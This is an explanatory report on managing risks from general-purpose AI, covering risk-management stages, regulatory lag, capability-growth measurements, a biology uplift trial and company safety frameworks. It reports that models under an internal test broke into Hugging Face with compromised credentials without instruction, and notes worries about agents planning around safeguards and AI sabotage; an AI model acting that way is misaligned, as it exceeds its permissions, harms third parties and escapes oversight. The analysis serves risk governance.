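# Mitigating the risks of general-purpose AI: why safeguards and rules lag behind capability growth

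## General-purpose AI, its risks and how they are managed

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different settings. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can draft letters, write computer code, answer questions about chemistry and, with the right tools, operate a computer. Image and video generators also count, as do some models that predict the shapes of molecules, since researchers can adapt them to many tasks. People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time frontier models.

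Developers make these models by deep learning. Very large amounts of text, images or other data pass through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the "weights") until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Because developers do not program the resulting abilities directly, they cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do and often cannot explain why it produced a particular output.

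The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the standard survey of the subject. The series originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on the technology. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. They used evidence published before December 2025, and later events have made some of what they wrote about the limits of AI out of date.

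### Why a fixed purpose matters for safety

A narrow AI system does one job, such as reading number plates at a toll gate. Its maker can describe the intended use in a sentence and list the conditions it must handle (rain, darkness, dirty plates) and the people a mistake would affect.

In conventional safety engineering, engineers identify what could go wrong when a product is used as intended or misused in ways its maker could reasonably foresee. They then assess how often each failure could happen and how bad it would be. Some industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This limit is meaningful because an airliner does a known thing under known conditions.

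General-purpose models fit poorly into existing standards and regulatory categories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main international standards for managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both date from 2023 and were written largely with narrow systems in mind. The standards ask an organisation to state its role, such as producer, provider or customer, but a customer that trains a general-purpose model further on its own data also becomes a producer. Regulators tend to sort products by sector or level of risk, and a general-purpose model belongs in several of these categories at once.

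Regulators could hold each product built on a model to the rules of its own sector, without regulating the model itself. That would deal with a bad medical chatbot, but it would do little about a criminal who uses the model directly or a flaw in the model that turns up in every product built on it.

### Three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

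Malicious use means using AI to cause harm deliberately, such as through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people intervening only for critical decisions.

Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. Many are mundane, such as invented citations in legal briefs. A far more serious case came in July 2026, when models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the models were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test and used stolen or compromised credentials to break in, which they had not been instructed to do.

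Both examples are cyberattacks, but a developer has different options for preventing each kind. It can close a criminal's account, but there is no account to close when the attack comes from its own test.

Systemic risks arise from widespread use, even when every single system works as it should. The labour market is the clearest example. The evidence up to late 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, but there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

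The July breach also shows how quickly a careful survey can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues knew of no attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish without people, and they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which they define as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. After the breach, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, used a broader definition, under which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. People eventually stopped the Hugging Face attack, so it probably falls short of the stricter definition, but it is much harder to rule out under the panel's.

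### The risk-management cycle

Risk management is the set of activities by which an organisation brings the likelihood and severity of harm down to a level it can accept. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into five stages, following the general standard ISO 31000:

1. Planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria, including the greatest risk that the organisation will accept (its risk tolerance).
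2. Identification looks for the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place.
3. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria from the planning stage.
5. Mitigation reduces the risk if it is too high.

Bengio and colleagues divide the same process into four parts, though the difference matters little. They combine analysis and evaluation into one part and put "governance", meaning who is responsible for what, in the middle.

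Engineers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. Residual risk is almost never zero. After each round of mitigation, the organisation has to re-estimate it and compare it with the criteria. If it is still too high, the organisation must either add more safeguards or keep the product off the market.

### One risk through all five stages

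Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A general-purpose model helps the criminals harvest email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing messages that trick staff into letting the malware in. The dollar figures below are invented to show how the stages fit together.

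At the planning stage, the developer has to write down what the model is for and how people might misuse it. For a model that writes code, the two lists overlap, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing and exploiting it. Methods for foreseeing misuse are immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The developer also needs a criterion for acceptable risk. One modelled on aviation might be that the model should add no more than $5 million a year to ransomware losses. In practice, most frontier developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards, and publish them in voluntary frontier safety frameworks. Such a threshold is easier to test for than a dollar figure, but it does not account for how many criminals would use the model or how well their victims can defend themselves.

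The next step is to identify the risks. The obvious source of risk is the model's skill at hacking, and company frameworks concentrate on such skills and tendencies. Risk also depends heavily on whether the model has internet access, which tools it can run, and what other software people have built around it. Databases of past incidents are of limited help because reporting is largely voluntary and favours cases that drew attention, and because they cannot include kinds of incident that have never happened. A developer who listed every way criminals might misuse a model in 2025 could easily have left out the possibility that models under test would attack a third party on their own.

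The next step is to analyze the risk with numbers. Suppose that, without AI, 100 groups each attack ten firms a year, one attempt in 50 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 20 successful attacks and $4 million in losses a year. If an unguarded model lets each group attack 20 firms and doubles the success rate to one in 25, there are 80 successful attacks and $16 million in losses. The inherent risk is then $16 million a year, and the model's marginal risk, the amount it adds to the baseline, is $12 million.

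The estimate is a simple product, but its inputs are hard to measure, and an error of a factor of two in any of them doubles or halves the total. Tests give some evidence of the success rate, but it is hard to interpret. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Another system that year placed in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Models have improved since, but most such tests still examine single skills, while an attack requires a chain of them. Outsiders have also added software around some models that made them better at hacking than tests before release had shown. The number of attacks is hard to interpret too, because a recorded rise may come from AI or from better detection.

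Evaluation is difficult even though $12 million is plainly more than $5 million, because the result depends on the baseline. If a rival's model on the market already gives criminals the same help, the developer can argue that its own model adds no risk and release it without safeguards, and the next developer can argue the same. Each model's marginal risk is then close to zero, even though total losses have risen from $4 million to $16 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and they find that developers do use different baselines, including competitors' models and their own earlier ones. It is also unclear how to weigh ransomware losses against the benefit to defenders who use the same model to repair their software, or how to combine those losses with very different risks, such as help with a biological weapon.

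Timing is a further difficulty, because product safety centres on the decision to release. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach had not been released, so a check at release would have come too late.

To reduce risk, safety engineers prefer to change the design itself, then to add guards and protective devices, and only then to use warnings and instructions. For AI, the main design choice is what training data to use. Leaving out dangerous material can work for whole fields of knowledge, but it is less promising for hacking because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. Developers therefore rely heavily on guards: filters that detect requests for malware, bans on known attackers, and limits that give only vetted users access to the most sensitive functions. Filters that are too strict hamper defenders, and attackers can avoid the guards altogether by using an open-weight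 model, whose trained weights are public, so anyone can run and modify it.

Suppose the safeguards prevent three quarters of the 60 extra attacks. The remaining 15 add $3 million of risk, bringing the total residual risk to $7 million. The model's $3 million share is within the $5 million limit. If the safeguards prevent only half of the extra attacks, the model's share is $6 million, which exceeds the limit. The decision therefore depends on how well the safeguards work in real use, and most AI safeguards have a short record. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should leave a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, but company frameworks often lack one.

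### Who acts, and what binds them

The table draws on Bengio and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues.

| Who | Where in the cycle | What they do | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, who train the model | All five stages | Safety frameworks, tests, filters, published documentation | Mostly voluntary; the EU and California require some of it |
| Deployers, who build it into products | Planning for their own use, mitigation, feedback from use | Usage records, reports of flaws | Mostly voluntary, with few common formats |
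| Outside testers | Analysis | Tests, simulated attacks, audits | Usually at the developer's invitation |
| Standards bodies | Planning and evaluation | Shared terms, methods and criteria | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts them |
| Governments | Evaluation and mitigation | Laws, their own tests, intervention at release | Laws bind; much guidance does not |

The work is less evenly divided than the table suggests. A developer of general-purpose AI largely sets its own risk tolerance, runs the tests and judges the results, whereas in US aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking the developer's judgement before release. Outside testers can solve this only partly at best, because the developer has often chosen them, paid them and decided what they may examine.

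Governments have begun to intervene in the release of AI models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. These decisions applied to particular models and did not establish what level of risk is acceptable in general.

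Agreement between countries is further off. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. They did not agree to slow AI development, and President Trump told the UN that the US rejects any global scheme to control AI. More than 20 other countries signed a letter asking UN members to explore an international institution for that purpose.

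The models keep changing, so a developer or regulator who has finished one round of the cycle soon has to begin another. Bengio takes a bleak view, saying in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The survey he chairs gives a somewhat more hopeful picture. It finds that general-purpose systems are on the whole becoming more reliable and secure, and that attempts to get round their safeguards succeed less often than they did, though still fairly often. Both views can be right, because safeguards can improve every year and still fall further behind capabilities. The UN panel also worries that agents may come to understand the safeguards around them and plan accordingly, a problem that steady improvement would not settle. Managing the risks therefore depends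 on whether tests, safeguards, company policies and laws can improve as fast as the models do.

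## Why evidence and rules lag behind capability

Lawmakers and safety researchers work more slowly than AI developers. Scholars call the resulting difficulties the pacing problem, Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma. These have different causes, and a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved, though writers on AI often treat them as a single problem.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than the technology it governs. In his chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the law professor Gary Marchant argues that this happens because legislators tend to write laws as though technology would stand still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades.

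The US Congress made the first mistake in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act. It based states' requirements on how far they exceeded the existing ozone limit, even though it had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit regularly. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense.

A law on AI could go wrong in the same way if it classified models only by the computing power used to train them. Much recent progress has come from other sources, such as further training after the main run and extra computing power while a model generates its answer. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes that rules based on training scale alone will probably be incomplete.

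Slow lawmaking has advantages too, because stable rules let people plan and a legislature that waits may avoid regulating the wrong thing. But in the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland says he thinks it would be a mistake for lawmakers to wait until a technology is close to public use. They learn a subject more easily if they follow it from the start, and early design choices become hard to undo once other systems depend on them. Marchant's suggestions include laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, compulsory periodic reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed instructions.

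### Collingridge's dilemma

A parliament that could pass a good law in a week would solve the pacing problem, but it would still have to know what the law should prevent. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

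Knowledge of a new technology's effects comes late because the technology is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that these effects become visible only as people build products with the technology, use them widely and fit them into social and economic life. But wide use also makes the technology hard to change, because companies have invested in it and customers rely on it.

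General-purpose AI is already becoming harder to control in this way. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and every business that rebuilds its work around a model gains a reason to oppose restrictions. Open-weight models are a harder case than Collingridge had in mind, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights. Control can therefore disappear on the first day, long before anyone has relied on the model or learned what it does.

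Collingridge thought that control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which contains several remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes. He also thought that society can correct a system of many small units more easily than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised, expensive equipment. Frontier AI looks more like the second kind. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between only three companies. Early ignorance is also rarely complete, since experience with similar decisions can help a society avoid big mistakes even when it knows little about the new technology.

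### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a choice policymakers face as AI improves rapidly. If policymakers act too early, on thin evidence, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

This resembles the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge expected knowledge to accumulate as a technology matured. With AI, researchers may finish studying a model after its developer has replaced it, and their results may not hold for the successor. Waiting therefore brings more evidence, but much of it concerns models that have become less important.

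Xavier proposes acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties openly, and revising the measures as results come in. Public institutions would set triggers in advance, so that a certain capability or pattern of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls or independent review. This seems sensible, and it avoids a new political argument each time a model improves. But Xavier drew the idea from a synthesis of earlier literature and did not test it on any institution. It also depends on someone noticing that a trigger has been reached, which requires good tests and honest reporting.

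### How fast capabilities grow

How much this matters depends on the speed of progress. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% task horizon. It refers to the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish the work in minutes.

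In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

Progress has since been faster. METR's January 2026 table implied a doubling time of only 89 days for models since 2024, but a modelling correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK government's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also gives roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Four months is probably the best single figure for recent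 progress, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Bengio and colleagues report a somewhat slower rise up to late 2025. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks more than tripled in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months.

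The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into a single score called the Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, and the increase from GPT-5 to Astra was equivalent to about 16 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A combined index is useful partly because single benchmarks quickly become too easy to measure further progress. Benaich notes that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests meant to challenge them for years.

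The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on its own set of hacking tasks, and results in 2026 exceeded the trend since 2024. These results matter more for safety than general measures of capability do, because attackers can use hacking skills directly.

### Growth during a delay

If a quantity doubles every D months, then during a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Over those 24 months, the task horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months (2^(24/7)) and 64-fold if it doubles every four months (2^(24/4)). If the best model could do 15-minute tasks at the start, by the end it could do tasks that take about 2 hours 40 minutes in the slower case and 16 hours in the faster one.

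The same formula applies to the interval between safety tests. Xavier suggests reviewing AI governance every three or six months, which gives the two shortest delays in the table.

| Delay | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review | 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Six-month retesting | 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
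| AI Act: entry into force to first duties for general-purpose models | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| AI Act: entry into force to enforcement of those duties | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |

Besides limiting growth between reviews, short intervals mean that a regulator does not need to know exactly how fast AI is improving. The two doubling times give results that differ by a factor of six over 24 months, but by a factor of only about 1.6 over six months. At the recent rate, a developer has to retest more often than every four months to keep growth between tests below a doubling.

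The 64-fold figure measures growth in the length of tasks, not how much less suitable the AI Act had become by the time the Commission could enforce it. Developers knew the rules in advance and could prepare. A duty to assess and report serious risks makes sense whether a model has a ten-minute or a ten-hour horizon, but a rule that prescribes a particular test would become outdated much faster. The calculation is mainly a reason to keep the parts of a law that depend on current capabilities easy to change.

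### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

One of the most important questions about malicious use is whether AI can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that people normally learn from a teacher. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. At the time, nobody had run a large trial of what novices could do with AI in a laboratory.

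Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who scored the results did not know which group each participant was in.

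The participants worked in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. After a basic liquid-handling exercise, the core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a modified virus that carried a fluorescent protein. The final task was measuring RNA. The tasks stood in for the steps a scientist takes to build a virus from its known genetic sequence.

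AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

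Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned. It gave a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect looks unlikely. People with AI also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

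Usage records help explain the weak result. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows hand movements better than text does. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed much.

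The trial was too small to settle the question. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. But so few people succeeded that even a real doubling of the odds would have produced only about nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of five. The researchers calculated that a trial like theirs had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect.

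Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the trial, and the companies had released newer models by the time of publication. The task horizon mostly concerns software and may not reflect progress in laboratory work, so the factor of 2.2 or 4 that the growth formula gives for these eight months would be misleading.

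Later models could remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. Better models or specialised biology tools could plausibly correct wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer tool that makes fewer such errors. Poor manual skills and difficulty recognising unhealthy cells are harder to fix through a chatbot. There is good reason to expect AI to become more helpful, but not to expect that help to grow as fast as benchmark scores. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their study also left out several things a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and carrying the project through from start to finish.

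No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026, so companies still have to decide on safeguards without knowing how much their current models help. The earlier trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so it does not prove that the companies were too cautious in 2025. Filters on biology questions look reasonable, since a developer can relax them if later trials also find little effect. Publishing a model's weights is much riskier because the developer cannot reverse it.

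### From speed to danger

Risk is not necessarily also doubling every four months, and there are good arguments against assuming that it is.

A task horizon does not measure risk. METR mostly times software work, and the horizon, like a capability threshold, leaves out how many people will misuse a model and how much damage they will do. The biology trial is a reason not to infer danger directly from test scores. But the horizon is still relevant to cyberattacks, which require many consecutive steps, all on computers. It may even understate the threat here because it requires a 50% success rate. That rate would be too low for a bank's software, but a criminal can often try again with little to lose. The horizon is best used to decide when to test for dangerous skills again.

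Epoch's index rises by about the same number of points each year, which is consistent with a horizon that doubles every four months. The horizon doubles three times a year, so each doubling corresponds to about five points on the index. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the scale. Regulators can plan for steady progress, but a long delay can still be harmful. At 14 to 16 points a year, the best score rises by 28 to 32 points in 24 months, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The trend also may not stay steady if AI takes over more of the work of AI research.

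People also adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Yet in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10% of people use it. Xavier points out that public bodies have to change their routines and data systems before they benefit. Slow adoption gives governments time to respond where the harm comes from widespread use, as with job losses. It helps much less with misuse and malfunctions. A single criminal group can cause serious damage with a new model, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Waiting for wide adoption would also lead back to Collingridge's dilemma, because more businesses would depend on the technology by then.

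AI helps defenders as well as attackers, but defences can take time to reach the people they protect. A software company can use a model to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. If defenders gain as much as attackers, faster progress need not cause more damage, and this may prove true for well-run companies. However, a repair protects customers only once they install it, so a hospital that updates its systems every three months remains exposed for up to three months, even if AI finds the flaw in minutes. Defence is slower still in biology, where a new vaccine needs testing and manufacture. The balance in cybersecurity remains uncertain and depends partly on who gets a new model first, so there is a good case for giving vetted defenders access before the general public.

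## Capability thresholds and company safety frameworks

Because evidence of harm tends to arrive late, AI developers try to decide in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. They publish these plans as frontier safety frameworks. In most frameworks, the developer promises that if a model gains a specific dangerous ability, it will put specific safeguards in place before releasing the model. In stricter versions, the developer must also have the safeguards in place before continuing development.

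### Tolerances and thresholds

A developer can state its risk tolerance as a likelihood and a severity of harm, such as at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk at which the developer has to act, for instance by holding back a release. Developers can set this threshold below their tolerance to allow for errors in the estimate. A capability threshold is based only on what the model can do, such as significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

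A model that crosses a capability threshold can pose little risk if only a few vetted scientists can use it, but it could far exceed any sensible risk threshold if the developer published its weights. Companies still rely mostly on capability thresholds because they have hardly any data for estimating risks as small as one in 10,000. Capability thresholds work only if someone has worked out how the capability would lead to harm and how much harm it would cause.

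*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full form of the conditional promise. The developer chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for risk, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses development or deployment until they improve.

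The invented ransomware figures show how a developer could find the matching level. The unguarded model added 60 successful attacks a year, and the developer's $5 million limit allows for 25, so the safeguards have to stop at least 35 of them, or about 58%. A cautious developer might require 75%, in case its tests overstate how well the safeguards work. Without the $5 million limit, the developer would have no way to judge what percentage was enough.

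### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It had hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and that competitors would adopt similar rules.

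Anthropic says it had to develop better filters for dangerous biology and chemistry requests to meet its own ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. By that account, this is a concrete case of a threshold leading to a safeguard. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind soon had a similar document.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count 12 that did. Six other signatories had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework. Several of the companies without frameworks release open-weight models, for which developers can least easily undo a mistake.

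### The current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The policy also has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, such as a model that helps train its successor, and another for the automation of research.

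For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher weapons threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses. But it recommends that the industry secure its models even against well-resourced attackers. This would probably require roughly Level 4 security on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone.

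The research threshold shows how hard such definitions are to write. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research "dramatically" accelerates AI progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the normal rate. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

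Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. It first clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. It then specified that AI help does not count if it only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024. That is close to a doubling, but it would meet the definition only if Anthropic also thought it plausible that automation had caused much of the change.

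The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

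Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reported in September that Google had added "tracked" levels below some of these and raised security for three types of dangerous capability. Lower levels can give a developer time to prepare before a model becomes seriously dangerous. Later that month, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, but withheld it from the general public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both the critical and the tracked levels.

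| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Levels | Four thresholds | High and Critical | Critical levels, some with tracked levels below them |
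| Safeguards | At least ASL-3 protections for weapons risks; regular risk reports | Before deployment at High; during development too at Critical | Include security levels that rise with capability |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Less fully documented: 12% for governance from Stelling and colleagues |

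One important difference between the frameworks is that Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that cyber operations were never a formal category in the policy, only a capability under assessment, and that Anthropic removed even this mention in February 2026. They suggest that the company may consider such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. That reading of "catastrophic" is defensible, but it leaves a large gap, since the US government directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities.

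Anthropic and OpenAI have legal obligations in addition to their voluntary frameworks, and they publish separate documents for those obligations. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond current law and define catastrophic risk differently.

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation and divided them into four groups of equal weight. A framework received 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

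Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice any of the 12 had promised on each criterion would score 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
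| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column helps separate problems that companies could solve now from those that need research. Governance has the largest gap between typical and best practice, probably because companies can borrow methods from other industries. Yet the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. In risk analysis, a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would still score only 39%.

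Companies scored lowest on searching for unknown risks. None scored above 10%, because their frameworks concentrate on known categories such as weapons and hacking. Every company also scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. None published probability or severity scores for its identified risks. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would have ready.

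Some promises also became weaker over time. xAI, the developer of Grok, set specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. xAI also released the model without publishing the test results it had promised.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' frameworks, so a careful company would score poorly if it published little, and a company that breaks detailed promises could still score well. They also checked whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold that was far too high. Scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score covers version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

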